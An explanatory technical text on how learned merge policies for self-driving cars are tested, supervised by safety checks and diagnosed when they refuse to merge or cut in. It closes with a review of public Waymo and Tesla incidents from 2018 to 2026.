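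The bound applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Lubars and colleagues trained one policy in traffic moving at 11 m/s, where it crashed in 0.55% of 4,000 tests. When they slowed the traffic to 7 m/s and kept the same time between cars, the gaps shrank from 8–17 m to 3–9 m, and the policy crashed in 85% of its attempts. More tests at 11 m/s would not have revealed the problem.

Splitting the results by situation also weakens the bound. In the grid above, 200,000 merges without a collision would give a very low bound on the overall crash rate. But each combination would have only 100 merges, so a crash rate of 3% would remain plausible in any one of them.

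### Which version of the network to keep

Training produces a series of networks, and the last may perform much worse than the best. Schester saved the three-car network every 25,000 episodes and ran each of the 100 versions through the test grid.

At first, the network always accelerated at the maximum rate. Collisions fell quickly once it began to brake as well, and the best version came after 350,000 episodes. Collisions later peaked around the 25th and 34th versions, which accelerated harder and more often. They rose again from about the 49th version, as the car braked more and more.

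In the full scene, the policy performed best after 4.325 million of 10 million episodes. By about 7 million, it had completely collapsed into constant braking, which would make a car stop on a real ramp.

The reward curve is not a reliable sign of such a collapse. In the full scene, the reward stabilized once the network did the same thing every time, which can look like successful training. In the three-car scene, the running average of the reward peaked around a million episodes, long after training had produced the best version of the network. A more direct test is to give the network very different situations and check whether its accelerations differ.

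Choosing a version by its test results can also make it look safer than it is. Suppose all 100 saved versions truly crash in 1% of merges, and the designer tests each in 300 merges. About five will have no crashes by luck, and the designer will pick one of those. To avoid this, the designer should choose the version using one set of tests and measure its crash rate on a new set.

Results also vary between training runs. Two of Schester's runs had identical settings but clearly different reward curves, because the starting network and the training situations were random. Lubars and colleagues trained three policies for each kind of traffic and reported the best. The best result shows what the method can achieve, but the average would show what to expect from a single run.

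### Testing among different kinds of drivers

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* introduced BehaviorBench in May 2026, a benchmark that tests the same policy in eight kinds of traffic. It uses 1,000 difficult scenes and 1,000 ordinary ones from Waymo's recordings. In four kinds of traffic, the other drivers follow the IDM, replay their recorded paths, imitate human driving or use a self-play policy, respectively. Three more kinds have aggressive, normal or cautious drivers, all controlled by one reward-conditioned network with different reward weights, and the eighth mixes these three types. The collision weight is 0.2 for aggressive drivers and 3.0 for the other two types.

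The benchmark computes a score for each scene:

$$\text{score} = N\,R\,D\,(0.2\,c + 0.5\,l + 0.3\,m)$$

*N* is 1 if the ego car caused no collision, *R* is 1 if it stayed on the road and *D* is 1 if it reached its destination. Each is 0 otherwise. The terms in brackets measure comfort, alignment with the lane and closeness to the lane's centre. A car that waits on the ramp until time runs out therefore scores zero, the same as one that crashes.

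The table gives average scores out of 100 in the difficult scenes.

| Ego car | Self-play traffic | IDM | Aggressive | Cautious | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play policy | 59.5 | 46.7 | 58.4 | 44.3 | 38.8 |
| Rule-based planner | 29.1 | 24.0 | 34.0 | 16.5 | 20.6 |

The self-play policy's at-fault collision rate was about ten times as high in IDM traffic as among its own copies, and the rate didn't improve steadily over 100 billion training steps.

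Both cars had more trouble with cautious traffic than with aggressive traffic. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* attributes the planner's trouble to hesitant drivers who block the way. A merge test should therefore include drivers who slow down without leaving a usable gap, as well as drivers who push ahead.

In ordinary scenes the ranking reversed: the planner scored 63.7 and the self-play policy 58.8 in IDM traffic. This planner can't change lanes, so its higher score mainly shows that ordinary scenes seldom require lane changes. A designer who tested only in such scenes would learn little about merging.

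The rules for deciding who caused a collision also matter on a ramp. Under the benchmark's rules, the ego car is not at fault if it is standing still, and if it is hit from behind, it is at fault only if it was changing lanes at the time. So a car that stopped at the end of a ramp, or had just finished cutting in, could cause a rear-end collision without raising its at-fault rate. Merge tests should report all collisions alongside the at-fault ones.

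### Finding the cause of refusals and cut-ins

Once the tests have separated refusals from crashes, the designer can look for the cause of each. The table lists six common causes of refusal.

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The reward makes stopping too cheap | The car enters safe gaps but stops if there is any risk | Work out the break-even chance of success, then retrain with a larger penalty for stopping |
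| Simulated drivers never yielded in training | The car waits even for a driver who is slowing to let it in | Test among drivers who always yield, then retrain with a mixture |
| Too much courtesy | The car gives up safe gaps if the lag car would have to brake slightly | Lower the courtesy weight and change nothing else |
| Training has collapsed | The car does the same thing everywhere, even beside an empty road | Compare its accelerations across the grid, then test earlier versions |
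| The traffic is unfamiliar | The car merges in its training traffic but refuses in other traffic | Change one traffic setting at a time until refusals begin |
| The safety check vetoes too often | The policy tries to merge, but the check replaces its actions | Log every veto and rerun the scenes in simulation with the check off |

The tests that need no retraining are a good place to start. Rerunning the cases where the car didn't merge, with the safety check off, shows whether the policy would have merged without it. Removing all other traffic shows whether the policy has collapsed into never merging, because almost any sensible reward favours merging onto an empty road. Replacing the other drivers with ones who always yield shows whether the policy can recognise when a driver is yielding.

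A stopping penalty that is too small and a courtesy weight that is too large are harder to tell apart, since either can make the car stop beside a narrow gap. The designer can take one case where the car refused to merge, simulate a merge from the same position, and add up each term of the reward for both outcomes. If the merge scores lower mainly because the lag car has to brake, the courtesy weight is probably too large. If the braking makes little difference, the penalty for stopping is probably too small for the risk involved.

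Cutting in has its own causes:

| Cause | Sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting costs too much, or crashing too little | The car takes smaller gaps the longer it has waited | Calculate how much crash risk the reward accepts to save a few seconds |
| The reward ignores other drivers' braking | The lag car often brakes hard, but collisions are rare | Add a penalty for that braking and retrain |
| Simulated drivers always brake in time | Collisions jump when drivers hold their speed | Test among drivers who never yield |
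| Copies in self-play always yield | The car is safe among copies but collides with other drivers | Test in traffic that contains no copies |

A car may fail to merge for several reasons at once. If it trained among drivers who don't yield and its reward barely penalizes stopping, correcting only one of these problems may change little.

### How a safety check works

A designer can add a safety check instead of retraining the policy, or do both. The safety check is a separate program that predicts the result of each action and replaces the action if the result looks dangerous.

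The check designed by Liu and colleagues predicts the other cars' accelerations with the IDM and their lane changes with a second standard formula. It then predicts the ego car's path. If the ego car would come too close to another car at any predicted step, the program rejects the action and chooses

$$a' = \arg\max_{a}\;\min_{k \le T}\; d_k(a)$$

where *d*ₖ(*a*) is the distance to the relevant cars *k* steps from now if the ego car takes action *a*, and *T* is the number of steps the program predicts. In other words, it picks the action that leaves the most room at the tightest moment. For example, if braking would leave at least 6 m and changing lane at least 9 m, it changes lane.

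This rule ignores progress. For a car that stays on the ramp, it counts only the distance to the car in front, so it will usually rank braking above accelerating. The prediction also covers less than two seconds, but a car travelling at 25 m/s needs about three seconds to stop, even if it brakes hard. The check could therefore approve a series of braking actions, each safe by itself, that leave the car stranded at the end of the ramp.

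Liu and colleagues tested the check in 30 episodes at each of three traffic densities. Without it, the car collided in 17% of episodes in light traffic, none in medium traffic and 10% in heavy traffic. With the check predicting three steps ahead, the car still collided at two of the densities, but predicting seven steps ahead prevented all collisions. Predicting nine steps ahead also prevented them all, though the car was slightly slower than with seven. The researchers think a longer prediction makes the car more cautious.

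Over all 90 episodes, the check reduced collisions from eight to none, which is unlikely to be chance. But with only 90 episodes, the true crash rate with the check could plausibly be as high as 3.3%. The simulated drivers also appear to follow the same formulas that the check uses to predict them, so its predictions were probably much more accurate than they would be on a real road.

Liu and colleagues don't report refusals. In heavy traffic, the car with the seven-step check averaged 25 m/s, about its starting speed, so it can't have stopped often.

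### A planner as supervisor

Lubars and colleagues used a complete planner as the check. It uses model predictive control (MPC), making a new plan after every step. It plans five seconds ahead and penalises closeness to other cars, hard acceleration, jerk and departures from a target speed. It predicts the other cars' motion without considering how they would respond to the ego car's plan.

Every 0.2 seconds, the program decides whether the learned policy or the planner controls the car:

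1. It simulates the next few actions of the policy. If the ego car would come within 10 cm of another car, the planner takes over.
2. It checks whether the planner could find a safe path from the position that the policy would reach. If not, the planner takes over now.
3. It compares the two plans. The planner takes over if the policy would stand still, or if the policy's plan covers less distance with more jerk.
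4. Otherwise, the policy stays in control.

The second step catches actions that are safe at first but later leave the car with no safe option, and the third guards against refusal. Lubars and colleagues found the third step especially useful when the planner had intervened and put the policy in an unfamiliar situation, which can happen because the policy had trained without a supervisor.

In the heaviest traffic, the cars were at most 9 m apart and travelling at 7 m/s. The ego car was 5 m long, so it generally needed another driver to brake before it could merge. The next table gives the results of 4,000 attempts per row and method. The planner alone never crashed.

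| Policy trained in | Tested in | Crashes, policy alone | Crashes, supervised | Time to merge: policy, supervised, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy traffic, 7 m/s | the same | 0.225% | 0% | 25.0 s, 28.8 s, 29.8 s |
| Traffic at 11 m/s | the same | 0.55% | 0% | 17.4 s, 18.1 s, 20.3 s |
| Medium traffic, 7 m/s | heavy traffic, 7 m/s | 21.2% | 0.175% | 23.3 s, 24.7 s, 29.8 s |
| Traffic at 11 m/s | heavy traffic, 7 m/s | 85.1% | 0% | 23.8 s, 24.4 s, 29.8 s |

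Supervision helped most in unfamiliar traffic, where the policy alone was unusable. Seven crashes (0.175%) still occurred under supervision that the planner would have avoided by driving the whole way. Lubars and colleagues suggest raising the minimum distance above 10 cm so that the planner takes over sooner.

In heavy traffic, the policy alone merged nearly five seconds faster than the planner, but the supervised car was only one second faster. At 11 m/s, where the gaps were larger, the supervised car kept about three quarters of the policy's advantage. The planner doesn't account for other drivers braking for the ego car, so it probably intervenes most when a merge depends on their braking.

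No attempt in these tests ended in a refusal. The policy's reward partly explains this, since waiting out the 100-second limit would have brought a 10-point penalty before discounting, the same as a crash. Lubars and colleagues also tried hundreds of settings for the planner and chose one that had merged every time. Their comparison chart leaves out the settings that sometimes failed to merge, usually because they were too cautious, so it doesn't show how easily a safety check can cause refusals.

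### What a check costs in refusals

The check by Yan, Cui and colleagues is based on a safe distance. A car needs enough room to stop without a collision if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. If both cars can brake equally hard, at *b*, the distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_{\text{ahead}}^2}{2b}$$

where *v* is the speed of the car behind, *v*_ahead is the speed of the car in front and *t* is the reaction time. The ego car may change lane only if it has a safe distance to the lead car and the lag car has a safe distance to it. If the policy's preferred action breaks the rules, a second network chooses among the remaining actions, followed if necessary by a third.

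In dense traffic, a rule like this can rule out every gap. Suppose all the cars travel at 7 m/s and the reaction time is half a second. The two braking terms cancel, so the safe distance is 3.5 m. The ego car needs 3.5 m in front, 3.5 m behind and 5 m for itself, or 12 m in all. Lubars and colleagues' heaviest traffic had no gap longer than 9 m, so the ego car could merge only if a driver made a large enough gap before it began to move over.

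Yan, Cui and colleagues tested each car in ten runs of 100 episodes. In a second, adversarial test, surrounding cars sometimes forced their way into the ego car's lane.

| Ego car | Normal: no collision | Normal: merged | Adversarial: no collision | Adversarial: merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 97.3% | 59.3% | 62.0% | 73.7% |
| Earlier check, takes the next-best safe action | 100% | 87.0% | 89.7% | 95.6% |
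| New check | 100% | 89.8% | 95.4% | 94.2% |

With the new check, one attempt in ten in normal traffic ended with the car neither crashing nor merging. That would be a serious problem on a motorway, but the other cars in this simulation started at only 5 to 6 m/s, so stopping mattered less.

The check can't be the only cause of those refusals, because the car without one refused to merge far more often. That car also had a simpler reward and may have learned to avoid crashes by staying off the main road. The researchers did not test their merging car with only the check removed, so their results don't show how many of its refusals the check caused. In the adversarial test, the new check prevented more collisions than the earlier one, but slightly fewer cars merged.

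The effect of a veto also depends on the ramp. Suppose a check wrongly rejects 60% of usable gaps. On a taper ramp where the ego car can reach only one gap, the check will block the merge 60% of the time. On a long parallel lane where the car can try five gaps, the check will reject all five only 8% of the time if its errors are independent. They probably aren't, because dense traffic makes all the gaps small at once.

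### Sharing control

Rahmani and colleagues combined learning and MPC more closely. Their policy sets only a target speed, ten times a second, and the controller works out the steering and acceleration. If the controller predicts an imminent collision, it overrides the target and slows the car steadily to a stop. This protection stayed on during training, so the policy learned to drive with it.

The policy trained only at intersections. There, the combination succeeded in 81.6% of episodes and collided in 18.2%, compared with 76.6% and 23.1% for the controller alone. The researchers deliberately made collisions nearly unavoidable in many of these scenes. They then tested the combination on a motorway merge without retraining it. With one or two other cars, both systems merged every time. With four, the combination succeeded in 83.3% of attempts and collided in 16.7%, compared with 87.8% and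 12.2% for the controller alone.

Neither system refused to merge, so every failure was a crash. Slowing down may be the wrong response when the danger comes from a faster car behind, and the controller assumes that other cars will hold their speed. The learned speeds worsened the results in dense merging traffic, probably because they suited intersections. A policy trained on ramps might have done better, but the result shows that an unsuitable policy can still cause crashes even with a safety layer.

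*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* uses a rule-based planner by default and a learned policy as the fallback, the reverse of the usual arrangement. The planner considers 15 possible plans. The learned policy takes over only when all 15 would end in a collision, leave the road or make no progress. Before acting, the program simulates the policy's most likely actions for one second and chooses the one with the best score.

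In difficult scenes with IDM traffic, this arrangement raised the planner's score from 24.0 to 48.5, slightly above the 46.7 of the policy alone. In ordinary scenes the combination scored 65.8, better than either part by itself. It directly addresses refusal, since the policy takes control when the planner is stuck, among other conditions. But the learned policy therefore drives only when the planner has found no acceptable way out, and a one-second prediction is the only check on it.

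## How self-driving cars merge on public roads

Videos, recall filings and company statements from 2018 to 2026 show self-driving cars on public roads refusing to merge, changing lanes abruptly and entering closed lanes. These sources rarely show how often this happens, and they don't show whether the reward caused it, because outsiders see only what the car did. In a simulation study, by contrast, the researchers know the reward function and can repeat a merge as often as they like.

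### A failed merge in 2018

In April 2018, a motorist in Tempe, Arizona, filmed a minivan that couldn't get onto a motorway. It belonged to Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The Truth About Cars' *Thwarted on the On-ramp* (2018) describes the video:

1. The van signalled as soon as the solid line beside its lane became a broken one.
2. There was a gap right next to it, but the car in front of the gap braked and the car behind moved into the van's lane.
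3. The van passed two cars and drew level with a larger gap. The line was still broken, but the van didn't move over.
4. The line became solid again. The van stopped signalling and left the motorway at the next exit.

The van did not merge, and because its lane led to an exit, it only had to take a detour. On a ramp that ended, it would have had to stop or force its way into traffic.

The article's guess is that the van held back because the solid line was coming up, which a human driver would have ignored. If so, Waymo could have fixed the problem by changing a traffic rule in the software. But the van may instead have predicted that another car would take the larger gap, or its reward may have penalized a detour less than a slightly risky merge. All three causes would look the same on video. One clip also doesn't show how often Waymo's vans failed, since few people post videos of smooth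 merges.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Seven years later, people in San Francisco noticed that Waymo's cars were waiting less. SFist's *It's Not Your Imagination* (2025) reported in June that the cars had begun to roll forward at crossings before a pedestrian was completely clear of the road.

Waymo confirmed that the change was deliberate. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, *Wall Street Journal*). He said Waymo needed assertive cars to expand in a city as busy as San Francisco, and that overly passive cars become disruptive.

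His argument matches the earlier point that a courtesy term should also count the drivers stuck behind the ego car.

Several observations in Bindley's article concern lane changes. One driver saw two Waymos zigzag in a two-lane tunnel by changing lanes at the same time. Another Waymo changed lanes without signalling. A regular passenger said the cars sometimes get closer to other cars than a human driver would. NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also mentions abrupt lane changes. These are anecdotes from city streets, and none describes a merge from a motorway ramp.

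Ludwick didn't explain how Waymo made the cars more assertive. A designer could do it by raising the penalty for waiting or lowering the penalty for making others brake. Better predictions of who will yield, or a new rule, could have the same effect without any change to the reward. Ludwick gave the example of a delivery truck blocking the lane, which the cars now pass even if they have to cross a double yellow line. He called such decisions trade-offs, which can be expressed in a reward function or in a list of rules in order of priority.

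Waymo told Bindley that its cars had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers. That figure doesn't show whether assertive driving is safer than the earlier style. To find out, Waymo would have to compare its own crash rates on similar roads before and after the change.

### Tesla's driving profiles

Tesla lets the customer choose how assertive the car is. Its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) system steers, brakes and changes lanes, but a person has to watch the road and take over when necessary. By October 2025, the system had five driving profiles: Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max. Tesla described Mad Max as driving faster and changing lanes more often than Hurry, and Sloth as driving more slowly and choosing lanes more conservatively than Chill.

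The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, told Reuters that month that it was in contact with Tesla to gather information about Mad Max. It added that the person behind the wheel remained fully responsible for the driving.

Tesla describes the profiles by speed and number of lane changes. The descriptions don't cover how small a gap the car will enter or how hard it will make the lag car brake, so it's unclear whether a Mad Max car cuts in often or only changes lanes often. They also don't cover how the profiles work. Each could be a set of reward weights fed to one network, as in Gigaflow, but Tesla could get a similar result by giving the same planner different speed limits and thresholds for changing lanes.

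A useful experiment would be to drive the same car down the same ramp in each profile and compare how often it merges ahead. Crash records from customers would be harder to interpret, because people who choose Mad Max may also drive at busier times, on faster roads, or with less attention. Other drivers share the risk of an aggressive merge but cannot choose the profile.

### Waymo's motorway service

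Waymo began driverless passenger rides on California motorways in November 2025. By late 2026 it offered motorway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, though it has suspended them twice.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | In six incidents, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into roadworks in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
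| 19 May | Waymo restricts motorway driving |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
| 25 June | Cars begin to return to motorways, with passengers from 29 July |
| 5 November | Three cars enter roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from its motorways, and Waymo suspends motorway rides everywhere |
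| 19 November | Waymo files another recall over closed motorway lanes |

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's explanation of the spring incidents. In the Bay Area, the cars drove between the cones that separated an open lane from a closed one. Waymo said the software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the roadworks, or both.

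The first half of that explanation is the closest any public statement here comes to describing a badly weighted reward. A car that penalises a hazard ahead heavily and a line of cones only slightly will drive through the cones to avoid the hazard. But engineers can also set priorities by hand, in a planner's cost function or a list of rules, and Waymo didn't say which method it used. The second half is about perception. If the car didn't recognise the roadworks, it would have entered them regardless of the penalty.

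A closed lane has little or no moving traffic, so a car that doesn't recognise the closure may treat it as an unusually large gap. A merge policy trained only on open roads would not have learned to avoid closed lanes.

Waymo's new software recognised roadworks better, prioritised them over other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered one. Because Waymo made these changes at the same time, an outsider couldn't have told which one was responsible even if the incidents had stopped.

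Closed-lane incidents continued in the autumn. Waymo counted eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, or about two a week, in its November filing, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Nobody was hurt and no car hit anything. The recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. As of 30 November, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy and had kept its driverless cars off motorways.

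California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless taxis from motorways, calling the service "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, Associated Press). The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can detect and respond to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other situations on the road, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The company has continued motorway tests with trained staff behind the wheel.

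### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In a traffic break, police cars slow or hold all the traffic on a motorway so that someone can clear the road ahead. On 6 November 2026, the California Highway Patrol was doing this on Interstate 280 in San Francisco when a driverless Waymo came up to the line of waiting cars. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a video in which the Waymo edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and pauses. An officer then swerves into the opening, and the Waymo stays in line. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the hard shoulder.

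Too high a penalty for delay could explain this, but a car with a moderate penalty would also look for an opening if it took the patrol cars for ordinary slow vehicles, or recognised them as police but had no rule for a traffic break. Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, favours this sort of explanation. In WPXI's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026), he says an automated car can identify everything on the road and still often "can't understand context".

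Waymo's remote staff, who can advise a car in unclear situations, may also have influenced what the car did. The Highway Patrol said it had no contact with Waymo about the incident, but that doesn't show whether anyone at Waymo was advising the car. The car may have hesitated because it was waiting for advice, reacting to a patrol car's movement, or switching between two plans with nearly equal scores.

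Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day as the closed-lane recall, concerning police directing traffic by hand at intersections. It followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo completed the software update for this problem on 6 November, the day of the traffic break.

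### What crash statistics leave out

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found in 2026 that Waymo's cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers. Domonoske reported for NPR in *Are robotaxis finally here?* that they are also much less likely to be the car that hits another. In Phoenix, the crash rate was 76% lower, according to *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

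The 68% figure covers crashes of every kind, so it can't show whether the cars merge well. If merges account for 5% of human drivers' crashes, a self-driving car could crash twice as often as people do when merging and still have 68% fewer crashes overall, provided it had 77% fewer crashes of every other kind. Domonoske also points out that the comparison includes people who drive very badly, and that many safety experts would prefer to compare the cars with careful or professional drivers.

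Waymo's own researchers, in a 2025 comparison covering 56.7 million miles on ordinary streets, sorted crashes into 11 types, including sideways contact between vehicles. This type would include many lane-change collisions, but it doesn't isolate merges, and the study didn't cover motorways, where ramp merges happen.

Two of the outcomes that matter most for a merge policy usually don't appear in crash records. A car that refuses to merge takes a detour or blocks the ramp, and a car that cuts in usually avoids a collision because the human driver brakes. The 11 closed-lane incidents in autumn 2026 also caused no collisions, so the most serious known problem with Waymo's motorway driving would not have shown up in its crash rate.

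Crashes can also make caution look harmless, because the driver who hits a stopped car from behind usually gets the blame, as under BehaviorBench's rules. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 in which someone was injured or an airbag opened. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period. In many of the crashes, other drivers had made serious mistakes. The Waymo cars' own mistakes were almost always excessive caution, as when one stopped on a motorway near the Golden Gate Bridge.

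Calculating a rate for merges would require the number of merges the cars attempted. According to IIHS, the US has no national requirement for companies to report even their total mileage. A useful record would cover every attempt to merge from a ramp, with the same outcomes and measurements as a test in simulation. Self-driving cars already track the vehicles around them, so companies could probably compile much of this from their own logs.

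### What companies publish about training

Companies have published some of their research on combining imitation with reinforcement learning. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022), Waymo researchers and colleagues trained a policy on more than 100,000 miles of recorded city driving. They trained it partly to imitate the human drivers and partly with a simple reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. In the most difficult test scenes, it failed at least 38% less often than a policy trained by imitation alone.

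The reward has no term for courtesy, waiting or merging ahead, so those habits have to come from imitation, as they do from the human anchor in Cornelisse and colleagues' self-play. This was a research policy, and its reward may have little in common with whatever runs in Waymo's taxis. If the taxis did work this way, their merging style would depend heavily on which human drivers the company had recorded, and an engineer could make them more assertive by changing the recordings.

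Ludwick's comments, the June recall filing and Tesla's profile descriptions don't include a reward function, a discount factor or an account of how the companies trained their cars, so nobody outside the companies can do the break-even calculations that are possible for Lin and colleagues' ramp or Schester's. The table gives possible explanations for four of the incidents. Only two of these explanations, wrong priorities and a failure to recognise the closure, come from Waymo, and both are for the cones.

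| What people saw | How the reward could have caused it | What else could have caused it |
|---|---|---|
| A van passes an open gap and takes the exit (2018) | A detour costs little compared with a risky merge | A rule about solid lines, or a wrong prediction about another car |
| A car changes lanes without signalling (2025) | Signalling earns nothing | A fault in the program that controls the signals |
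| Cars drive between cones into a closed lane (2026) | Avoiding another hazard counts for too much | The car doesn't recognise the closure, or its map doesn't include it |
| A car tries to pass a traffic break (2026) | Delay costs too much | The car takes the police for slow traffic, or follows bad remote advice |

Waymo could test these explanations by replaying each scene in simulation and changing one part of the system at a time. Outsiders don't have the logs or software to do this. Even after investigating the cones, Waymo wrote "and/or" in its filing, which left unclear how much of the problem came from priorities and how much from perception.
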